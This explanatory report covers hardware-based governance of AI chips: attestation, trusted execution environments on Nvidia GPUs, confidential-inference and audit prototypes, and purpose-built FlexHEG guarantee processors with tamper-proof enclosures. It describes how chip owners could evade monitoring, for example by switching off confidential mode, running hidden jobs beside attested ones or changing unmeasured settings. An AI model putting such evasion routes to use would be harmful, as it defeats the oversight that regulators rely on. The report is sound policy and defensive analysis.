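# Repurposed Confidential Computing or Purpose-Built Governance Hardware for AI Chips

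## What AI chips can already prove and what governments want them to prove

AI chips are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that firms such as Nvidia build for training and running AI models in data centres. A large training run can use thousands at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments that want some control over advanced AI have focused on the chips: training needs physical sites that draw a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count units of computation. But once a chip has left the factory, a government has few ways to know where it went or what its owner does with it.

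Chips themselves could provide proof in two broad ways. The repurposed route uses existing security features for governance. Chipmakers already sell these features to protect customers' data, and they could be used as they are or with an update to the firmware (the low-level code that runs a device's components). The purpose-built route adds hardware designed for governance, inside the chip or next to it. Both routes build on the same mechanism, which lets a chip send a distant party a statement that is hard to fake.

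### How a chip proves something

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient scans on a rented AI chip in someone else's data centre. Before sending anything, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the firmware. It cannot inspect the machine, and it cannot rely on what the software reports, because the operator could have written that software to give false reports. The hospital needs to base its check on something the operator could not have changed.

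Engineers call this starting point the root of trust. It is a small piece of hardware and fixed code that the manufacturer builds into the chip, and every later check relies on it. On chips that can prove things to outsiders, it includes a secret key that produces digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one without the secret key.

In secure boot, the fixed code runs first when the chip powers on. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that this needs no secret on the device, because the chip holds only the manufacturer's public key, though the design has to prevent anyone from overwriting it. Secure boot limits what runs on the chip, but on its own it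 gives the hospital no evidence of what is running.

The evidence comes from measurements. A measurement is a hash of the code the chip loaded, a short string that changes if the code changes. Each stage of start-up measures the next before handing over control. In an example from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system. A doctored bootloader could report false measurements of what loads after it, but it cannot alter its own measurement, because the read-only memory took that before the bootloader ran.

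The hospital now sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs the report with its attestation key, a secret key that it keeps for this purpose. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report. To check the signature, the hospital follows a chain of certificates. The chip's permanent identity key has signed the certificate for the attestation key, the manufacturer has signed the certificate for the identity key, and so on up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which the hospital holds its own copy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces a chain of five certificates and a report with 64 measurement records on Nvidia's H100 chip. Last, the hospital compares the measurements with the hashes the manufacturer publishes for good firmware. If they match, it sends the scans.

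The whole procedure is called attestation, and it depends on the keys being secure. As Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or gets a false key certified, could in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. The hospital therefore has to trust the manufacturer instead of the data centre.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what such a report contains today: the hardware model, a unique identifier for the chip, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, whether the random number matches, and whether the measurements match the published ones. The list has no field for the chip's location, the amount of computing it has done, or the AI model it is running.

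### Trusted execution environments

Genuine firmware does not by itself keep the scans private. The operator of an ordinary server can read whatever is in its memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Encryption had long protected data in storage and on the network, but the data still had to be readable while the processor worked on them. Attoresi's *Confidential computing* explains that this became a bigger problem when organisations moved their processing out of their own data centres and lost direct control of their data.

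The chipmakers' answer is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware blocks access to the area, encrypts what leaves it, or both. Confidential computing is the commercial use of TEEs. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), which gives the industry's standard definitions, requires that outsiders be unable to view or change the data in a TEE, or to change the code that runs there. Its list of possible outsiders includes system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

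Attestation lets a remote customer check that a TEE's isolation is switched on. Without it, the customer has to trust the operator. On a machine with AI chips, the customer needs two reports. Nvidia's GPU TEE works only together with a TEE on the central processor (CPU) that directs the GPU, so the CPU's report covers the customer's program and the GPU's report covers the GPU.

Companies already sell services on this basis. Gloria Z describes private AI products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil that let a user's device check an attestation before it sends a prompt. The big model providers use the technology less consistently. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI, and none of the four providers it reviewed exposed Nvidia's feature through its programming interface.

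The Consortium's aim for commercial TEEs is that snooping should not be "economically or logically viable", but it concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as scraping a chip open and probing it under an electron microscope, from what confidential computing is meant to stop. A cloud provider is unlikely to attempt such an attack to steal a hospital's scans, but a government that meant to cheat on a treaty might.

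### A cloud company in Singapore

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, shows what proof looks like at present. US authorities allege that it diverted advanced AI chips to China. By 12 November 2026, Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The US Commerce Department still put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). In a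 wider crackdown, Washington began to require export licences for advanced chips going to several Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026). Singapore is now working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

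In a hypothetical case, a cloud company in Singapore owns 10,000 exported AI chips and rents them out, and a foreign government wants assurance about them. The company is the owner, since it holds the chips and controls the building they are in, and the government is the verifier. The government could learn from a census by lawyers how many chips were in the racks on the day of the count, but it would probably like to know four things continuously.

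Governments would like to know where AI chips are. Attestation shows that a chip with a particular identity exists and is switched on, but the chip would return the same report from Shenzhen as from Singapore. Verifying its location requires an additional method, such as timing the chip's replies to a server at a known place.

Governments would also like to know how much the chips compute. Regulators measure AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a round figure that Gloria Z uses, 10,000 chips at full speed reach that number in under twelve days. The totals currently come from the developers, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical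 means of checking them.

Attesting one program on a chip does not show how much computation the chip performed in total. The company could show the government a properly attested program on every chip while the hypervisor started a second protected program beside it, and neither program could detect the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre of this size. If 1% of its computing power went unreported, the hidden part would perform 10^17 FLOP per second and would pass 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 100 days. The government therefore needs an account of everything the chip did.

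Existing features come closest to answering the question of what the chips run. The company might declare that its chips only serve finished models to users and never train new ones. It could log each job, using hashes in place of the model and the data, and attestation could tie the log to known software. Ansari lists other claims that a TEE might one day support, such as that a developer ran a given safety test or that training stayed under a threshold. One weakness is that a measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Software can change afterwards, and an approved program can be loaded while a different one does the work.

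Finally, the government may want to be able to stop the chips from running, for instance if they turn up in the wrong country, but an attestation report cannot do this.

### Reporting and enforcing

Reporting means that the chip supplies evidence of where it is, how much it computes and what it runs, and people decide what to do about it. Enforcement means that the hardware itself slows down or shuts off when a condition fails, for example when a usage licence (a signed permission with a time or quantity limit) runs out.

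*Beyond Training* further divides reporting into monitoring, which gives a regulator an account of what happened, and verification, which gives evidence that the account is true. A spreadsheet of chip-hours from the Singapore company would be monitoring. If each chip signed its own figures, that would be a step towards verification, though the signatures would add little if the owner could feed the chips false numbers.

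Existing TEEs can support reports but not enforcement because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains, nothing makes the owner use them. A TEE makes the record of a job harder to falsify, but it doesn't prevent the owner from running another job with no record. In the Singapore case, the government would get reliable reports from chips that run the approved software and no reports from the rest. A missing report may be enough if the government can respond by sending inspectors or cutting off further sales.

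Enforcement also requires stronger tamper protection than reporting does. Petrie and Aarne argue that for reporting, tampering only has to leave traces, because a verifier who finds them later can still act. If a chip has to stay within a limit in the future, its enclosure must disable it before an attacker gets past the limit. This may partly explain why designs for enforcement lag behind. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes them as still largely policy proposals, without circuit designs that anyone could build.

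### From existing features to new circuits

The repurposed and purpose-built routes are the ends of a range, and Petrie and Aarne mark out four places on it.

The nearest-term approaches use existing chips. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on records of AI training that rely on the TEEs already in CPUs and GPUs. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which then signs all later code and data. An auditor with the full logs can check that the training ran as claimed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method that also needs only software. It gives the GPU large matrix multiplications and similar puzzles, and measures the GPU's use from how quickly the answers come back. The method assumes that slower or more distant hardware could not keep up.

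A firmware update could go further and make enforcement possible on chips already in use, for instance by requiring them to get a fresh authorisation periodically to keep working. Secure boot accepts only firmware with the right signature, so an outside group would need the component's manufacturer to sign the update.

Other approaches use devices outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, with a version that also checks the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply wire, and used the readings to distinguish permitted work from prohibited training. Such devices can be used with chips already in data centres, but an owner may also find it easier to disconnect them or make them report false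 results.

At the far end, some proposals add new circuits to the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Only the leading chip designers could build this in, and the 10,000 chips already in Singapore would never have it. Other proposals could go in more than one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes flexHEG, which combines a processor that monitors the AI chip with a tamper-proof enclosure. Engineers could fit it to existing machines or design it into new ones.

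US legislators have so far left the choice open. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, under which the mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The Commerce Department would decide which, and periodic on-site audits would qualify.

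## The case for using the attestation that chips already have

The main argument for the repurposed route is that AI companies already want to sell products that need much of what a regulator would need. Gloria Z made this argument in June 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If this is right, governments could add their own checks to these products instead of waiting for new hardware.

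### Building on products that companies want to sell

The argument assumes that an agreement to limit dangerous AI would fail without verification, because each party would have strong reasons to cheat, especially if it suspected the others of cheating. The best proof of compliance would be a machine that physically cannot do the forbidden thing. A robot arm too weak to lift more than 5 kilograms, for example, is unlikely to hurt anyone, whatever its software does. Chipmakers could in theory build a chip with one approved model hardwired into it, but developers change their models too often for such a chip to sell. Gloria Z instead proposes a general-purpose chip on which nobody can run forbidden software undetected.

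Companies that sell private AI services are already working on a similar problem, since they want to convince users that the companies cannot read their messages. An auditor could use the same attestation checks. In the Singapore example, the foreign government could request an attestation from every server, as a customer's phone does, without seeing any customer's data.

The next premise is that privacy and oversight are compatible, though many people fear that enforcing rules on AI would mean reading everyone's chats. Gloria Z proposes that auditors check how the software handles data rather than the data itself. A company's attested software could pass every prompt through a safety filter, record how much computation each answer took, and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An auditor who had reviewed the code and checked the attestation would know the software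 was doing this without having to read any prompts.

A reader of Gloria Z's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that governments would not stop at monitoring that preserves privacy. The reader thought it was a short step from there to monitoring that destroys privacy, and that agencies wanting to take that step would exploit the systems already built. Attestation partly answers this objection because users could see that the measured software had changed, but they could do little about it if the law required the new version.

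The argument also depends on the technology being ready. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. Intel and AMD now offer confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system and the ordinary programs on it, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out. The alternatives are less practical. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method that can show which model produced an answer without revealing the model, but they slow the computation by several orders of magnitude. New governance chips would take years to arrive.

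If all this holds, governments could add compliance checks to infrastructure that trillion-dollar companies had built for their own reasons, without having to persuade them to give up profit. The companies would do much of the security work, since a weakness that let a data centre fake its attestations would also put customers' secrets at risk.

However, the incentives overlap only partly. A hospital wants to know that its own job ran properly but has no reason to care what else the data centre did that day, whereas a government does. The market may therefore supply good evidence about each declared job but none that every job was declared. Gloria Z counts this among the problems with no settled design, and concedes that companies gain little from defending against extreme adversaries, such as a state that holds the chips and may have influence over the firm that made them.

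### How Nvidia's version works

How much a government could build on existing features depends largely on Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Its GPUs have a Confidential Computing mode, which the company describes in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Much of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues worked out further details by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its software.

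Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. Only one small security processor on the chip can read the key. Later, the server's operator turns on Confidential Computing mode. The GPU stores this setting in a small attached memory chip and applies it at the next reset.

When the GPU restarts, its root of trust checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. The GPU then derives the attestation key from its secret and measurements of the firmware, which ties the key to both the chip and the firmware. It also turns on a firewall against the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues tested this firewall by reading about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 from outside. The share of addresses that returned data was 7.94% with confidential computing mode off and 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. Nvidia has not published what most of those 1,042 addresses are for.

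Next, a confidential virtual machine starts on the CPU. Nvidia's driver inside it sets up a shared encryption key with the GPU, so the operator's software can carry messages between the two but cannot read them. Because the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, the two sides exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Both sides count the messages, so they can detect one that someone has recorded and sent again. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, does not need the bounce buffer if the CPU supports a newer type of encrypted connection.

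The virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificates and signed report, much as the hospital did before it sent its scans. It downloads the correct measurements for that version of the driver and firmware from Nvidia, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The user can now mark the GPU as ready, and it won't run programs until they do. When the job is over, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

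A remote customer needs the CPU's report as well as the GPU's. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks both reports together. If they pass, the customer can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model.

Customers can use all this without changing their programs, which strengthens the case for repurposing it. Nvidia makes the keys, publishes the correct measurements and keeps the list of revoked certificates, so a government that used these reports would depend on Nvidia for as long as it used them.

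### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's GPUs have checked the signature on their firmware since the Volta generation. Nvidia introduced the on-chip root of trust and attested start-up only with Hopper, the generation of the H100, so older chips cannot produce attestation reports.

A protected workload on Hopper can use one GPU or all eight in a server, but in the eight-GPU mode the GPUs exchange data unencrypted. Blackwell also allows up to eight and encrypts the links between them. Software support took longer than the hardware. Release notes from Nvidia (2025) listed only a single-GPU mode for the Blackwell B200 in the same month that Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU mode.

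The Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia announced it at the CES trade show in January 2026, and VentureBeat called it the first platform to protect all three across a rack. Nvidia says the chips are now in full production.

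A rack of this kind can serve a very large model, but a large training run may need thousands of GPUs. The Singapore company's 10,000 chips would make up 1,250 protected groups if they were Blackwells in eight-GPU servers, or 139 if they were Rubins in racks. The government would need a report from every group. To verify a training run, it would also need evidence of which groups had worked on it together.

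### What it costs to switch on

Owners would be more willing to use the mode if it slowed their chips only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on the same server of eight B200s with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection made a large language model answer requests about 1.5% more slowly on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With unmodified serving software, a single GPU lost 34% to 39% of its speed.

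The gap between these figures comes from communication, since the GPU's arithmetic is about as fast in either mode. Sending one command from the CPU to the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and nearly 16 with it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of a model's work, and it took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they bundled the commands into one, the penalty fell to 4%. The unmodified serving software also left the GPU idle while the CPU collected each piece of output, and a patch that moved this copying into the background removed most of the loss.

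Nvidia measured similar losses on its own B300 chips, between 1% and 7.5% depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study reporting that data transfer also mattered on the older Hopper chips.

Confidential computing slows training more than it slows serving models. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13% loss of speed when training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and encrypted links carry less data. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take ten to fifteen days longer. The figure for a large run could differ, since they did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Training is also the work that governments most want to verify, and an owner might leave the confidential mode on for serving models but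 object to it for training.

### Early governance prototypes

Several groups have used TEEs for governance tasks, mostly on a small scale. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, carried out the earliest of these demonstrations with the start-up Mithril Security. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a scenario in which a country leases a powerful model to an ally. The lender, called the custodian, wants to hide the model's weights from the borrower, see how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to shut it off.

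Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the system worked. The borrower's server started without the model and sent an attestation to the custodian's server. The custodian checked that the right software was running in a genuine TEE, then sent the encrypted model. Before answering each query, the software in the TEE checked with the custodian's server that the borrower had allowance left. When the allowance ran out, the model stopped answering until the custodian granted more. If the custodian turned off its server, every query failed.

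The demonstration ran a small medical model, COVIDNet, on an Intel CPU. Its makers said it was too slow for real use and that they still had to address certain hardware attacks. The demonstration showed that software inside a TEE can meter and limit the use of a model. But it counted queries, not FLOP, and it controlled only the leased model, so the borrower could have run any other model on the same machine without the custodian's knowledge.

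The two organisations then turned to training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a tool called AICert, which uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found on most server motherboards. The module records hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts, and then of the training code, the data and the finished weights. It signs these hashes to produce a certificate that links the weights to the software and data used to make them. Anyone who has the training data can check that its hash matches the one in the certificate. When the paper was published, the tool worked with GPUs but covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no outside party had audited it.

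Most of the recent work concerns safety tests by outsiders. A developer does not want to give testers its model's weights, and testers do not want to show the developer their questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating proprietary models, argues that outside tests need privacy for both sides and that existing methods protect the testers particularly badly.

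*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to audit a model inside a TEE. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads its encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a member of the public later uses the model, each answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it. This would stop a developer from passing the audit with one model and then selling access to another.

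They tried the audit on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The TEE they used works only with CPUs, so they compressed the model to fit. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and was about a hundred times slower. Processing 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. The CPU was the main reason, since the same work cost $2.61 on a CPU with no TEE. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest that on a current GPU, the protection itself might add only a few per cent.

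Other tests have used GPUs. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, which used the TEE on Nvidia's H100. Anthropic supplied an openly available model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute tested it on biology questions. Both the model and the questions were already public, so neither side had a real secret to protect, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. OpenMined, which develops the PySyft software behind both projects, says two organisations have since used it to test a proprietary model close to the frontier while each kept its own material hidden from the other.

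NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes replacing the auditor with an open-source language model that runs inside a TEE and carries out commands on private data. Both parties must agree on the commands beforehand.

In each of these evaluations, the developer volunteers a particular model for testing. The evaluations are good evidence that a TEE can verify what happened in a declared job, even when the parties do not trust each other, but they have much less bearing on a company that wants to keep a model secret from the government altogether.

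### A design for everyday use

A regulator would need this kind of evidence from services with millions of users, not only from occasional tests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sketches how such a service could work when the model's developer, the user, and the cloud company that runs the machines may not trust one another.

The design keeps the program in the TEE separate from the model. The program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so all three parties can read its source code. The weights arrive encrypted, and the program can decrypt them only after passing attestation. Because the loader does not depend on any particular model, the developer can release new models without changing it. This could spare a regulator from reviewing a new program every time a company updates its model.

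Reading the source code is not enough, because attestation covers the compiled program, and whoever compiled it could have added code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party compile the program independently and check that the results are identical. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file, and Gloria Z notes that most software does not yet meet that standard.

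Another commercial reason for using TEEs is to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be most dangerous, including models that foreign states might try to steal. A developer that followed this advice would already have much of the equipment an auditor needs. But their design leaves out training and the links between AI chips, so it covers only part of what a government would want to check.

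### What the feature leaves out

Nvidia built Confidential Computing mode for a customer who wants protection and an operator who has agreed to provide it. In governance, the operator may want to hide something. Its simplest option is to leave the mode off, since the GPU works normally without it and whoever runs the server controls the setting. The foreign government in the Singapore example could require the company to keep the mode on, but the government would have to know about every chip to notice that one had stopped reporting.

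An owner who leaves the mode on could still change the approved program's behaviour through its settings, without altering the program itself. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. What the software does afterwards can depend on settings that nobody measured. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits treated such settings as a major source of weaknesses. The start-up Tinfoil reduces the risk by also measuring a configuration file and a small program that enforces it. A verifier would have to check for gaps like these in every system it relied on.

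The mode also makes it harder to find out how much a chip is used. GPUs have performance counters, registers that tally activity such as operations or memory traffic so that engineers can improve their programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns these counters off in the full version of the mode because someone watching them might be able to work out what a customer's program was doing. The counters are available in a separate mode for software developers. A government that insisted on full protection would therefore lose one of the few existing sources of data on how busy the chips are. The program inside the TEE could keep its own count, as Mithril's did, but that would leave out whatever else the chip had done.

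A failed attestation also does not stop the chip. The customer withholds its data or model, but the owner can still use the chip for something else. Withholding was enough in the Mithril demonstration because the borrower needed a model that only the custodian could supply. A company with its own model and data needs nothing from the verifier and can keep training with confidential computing mode switched off.

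## The case for hardware designed for governance

Nvidia could close some of these gaps with better software, but supporters of purpose-built hardware see a deeper problem, which is that commercial confidential computing is designed for an owner who is willing to cooperate and a verifier who trusts the company that made the chip. Rival states that agree to limit AI can't assume that either condition holds.

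### Why rivals might need their own hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware that could do the job of a neutral inspector, because rival governments have difficulty checking on one another. If a state let its rivals' inspectors into its data centres, they might learn enough to copy its technology. Ideally, a neutral inspector would look at everything and tell the other states only whether anyone had broken the rules, but the major powers are unlikely to agree on anyone they trust that much.

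Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs and used attestation to check on each other. To check American data centres, China would have to rely on certificates from Nvidia, an American company that Washington might be able to pressure into certifying false keys. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips from Huawei. Each government would also control the data centres under inspection on its own soil, and could assign its best engineers to attack the chips inside.

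*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt commercial designs. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing, and their customers can rarely judge how secure the products are. Companies also usually design the chips to stop attackers weaker than a state. Reviewers may miss deliberate weaknesses, and some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Physical defences are even harder to review than cryptography, because the science behind them is less settled.

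Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to produce hardware that rivals could trust. Experts from all sides could review an existing design in detail. They could also design something new together and justify each choice openly, which would make it harder for anyone to hide a weakness. If they could not work together, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and a device containing both would lock whenever their outputs differed. A third country could then trust the device as long as it believed the blocs were not colluding.

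A good design works only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie want monitors in the factories, independent testing, and random allocation of finished devices, so that nobody can steer a doctored batch to a particular buyer. Inspectors would also test about one device in a thousand much more thoroughly. If a factory made 1,000 doctored devices, this sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. With 100 doctored devices, the chance falls to about 10%, so the sampling would work only alongside the other checks.

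The case for purpose-built hardware is strongest for treaties between rivals. Petrie and Aarne accept that software running in existing TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major attack on its own chips from whistleblowers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also concedes that states that trust one another enough might need only simpler methods, such as inspections.

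### What each side would want from the hardware

The idea for FlexHEG came from David Dalrymple, a computer scientist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which later commissioned a three-part study of it. Dalrymple's *flexHEG* (2025) sets out the conditions a device must meet to count as a FlexHEG. They build on three standard goals of computer security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means that nobody else can alter it, and availability means that nobody can stop the owner from running a computation. Dalrymple wants the owner to keep full control of confidentiality and integrity, and a governing authority to have a limited say over availability.

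The owner must be able to trust that the device will never leak or alter its data, whatever firmware is installed later. Otherwise a government could present the device as a safeguard and then use it for secret surveillance. For the same reason, the device has to work without any outgoing connection. New rules could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. This setup would also suit work on very dangerous AI systems, which Dalrymple does not want to give any channel to the outside world.

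The authority must be able to block forbidden computations even if the owner resists with covert help from a foreign government. Dalrymple wants anyone who cuts a machine open to find a chip that no longer works and holds no readable data. In return, the device may restrict the owner only under published policies, so that the authority has no secret way to shut down the owner's AI services.

Dalrymple also wants the authority to have the ability to change policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency. The procedure for changing policies should also be changeable, so that a scheme run by one country could later admit others without new chips. An update should be able to rule out certain future policies permanently, so that governments could make promises they could not later break. The system has to work on clusters of any size with little overhead, or it would be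 useless for large training runs. Its cryptography also has to withstand quantum computers, which could arrive during the hardware's lifetime.

### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a first detailed design. A secure enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a small second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's activity, check it against a set of rules and sign statements about the result. It could also stop the AI chip by blocking its communications or limiting its power.

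One argument for a separate guarantee processor is that outsiders could inspect it. A GPU's design is full of trade secrets, but the guarantee processor's design could be simple enough to publish in full. Auditors could then scan randomly chosen samples and compare them with the published design. Manufacturers could also use the same processor with different AI chips. However, a smuggler might intercept AI chips before the factory adds the guarantee processor. To guard against this, the factory could pair the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip would not run without its guarantee processor.

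The guarantee processor can be much slower than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU. The processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers for its keys, and enough memory for months of logs. A device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, which would protect it against a hidden flaw in one of them. However, each additional supplier might also try to sabotage the AI chip.

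The enclosure protects both chips. In one design, a fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and sensors detect if drilling changes the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the machine. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements.

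Enforcement would also require the enclosure to destroy the AI chip. It could trigger thousands of tiny one-way switches in the chip's circuits, apply a damaging voltage, or ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

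An enclosure would have to release heat and allow repairs, as well as withstand a state's engineers. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that even a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would leave a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Large clusters also break down often. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions.

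If each enclosure held one AI chip, technicians could replace the whole unit when the chip failed. Engineers could design an enclosure for an entire rack more quickly, but technicians would have to open it for repairs unless it included spare chips from the start. An attacker who broke into it would also reach every chip in the rack.

### Connecting the processor to the AI chip

In the most secure arrangement, which Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock, all data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. The verifier then does not need to trust the AI chip or understand how it works. The guarantee processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure and controls which other chips receive the key, so it can identify which chips are working together. This helps reveal a huge training run, in which any one chip may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

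It is hard to encrypt data as fast as an AI chip moves it. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes per second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting these flows would take the equivalent of 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively.

The cheapest of these points to guard is the network card, and an outside group could build a replacement for it. Amazon already uses non-Nvidia cards in its NVL72 systems. But GPUs in the same rack also exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. A guarantee processor on the card would have to read the GPUs' memory to monitor this traffic, and a skilled attacker might be able to falsify the readings. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode also blocked other companies' devices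 from reading this memory, so Nvidia might have to change that mode before a guarantee processor could work with it.

They also consider several other places for the guarantee processor:

| Place | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A new circuit on the AI chip | Sees the chip's internal state, and attackers cannot easily alter its signals | Needs the chip designer's help and cannot reach existing chips |
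| The AI chip's memory | Can record the state of the model during training | Memory makers would first have to add programmable processors |
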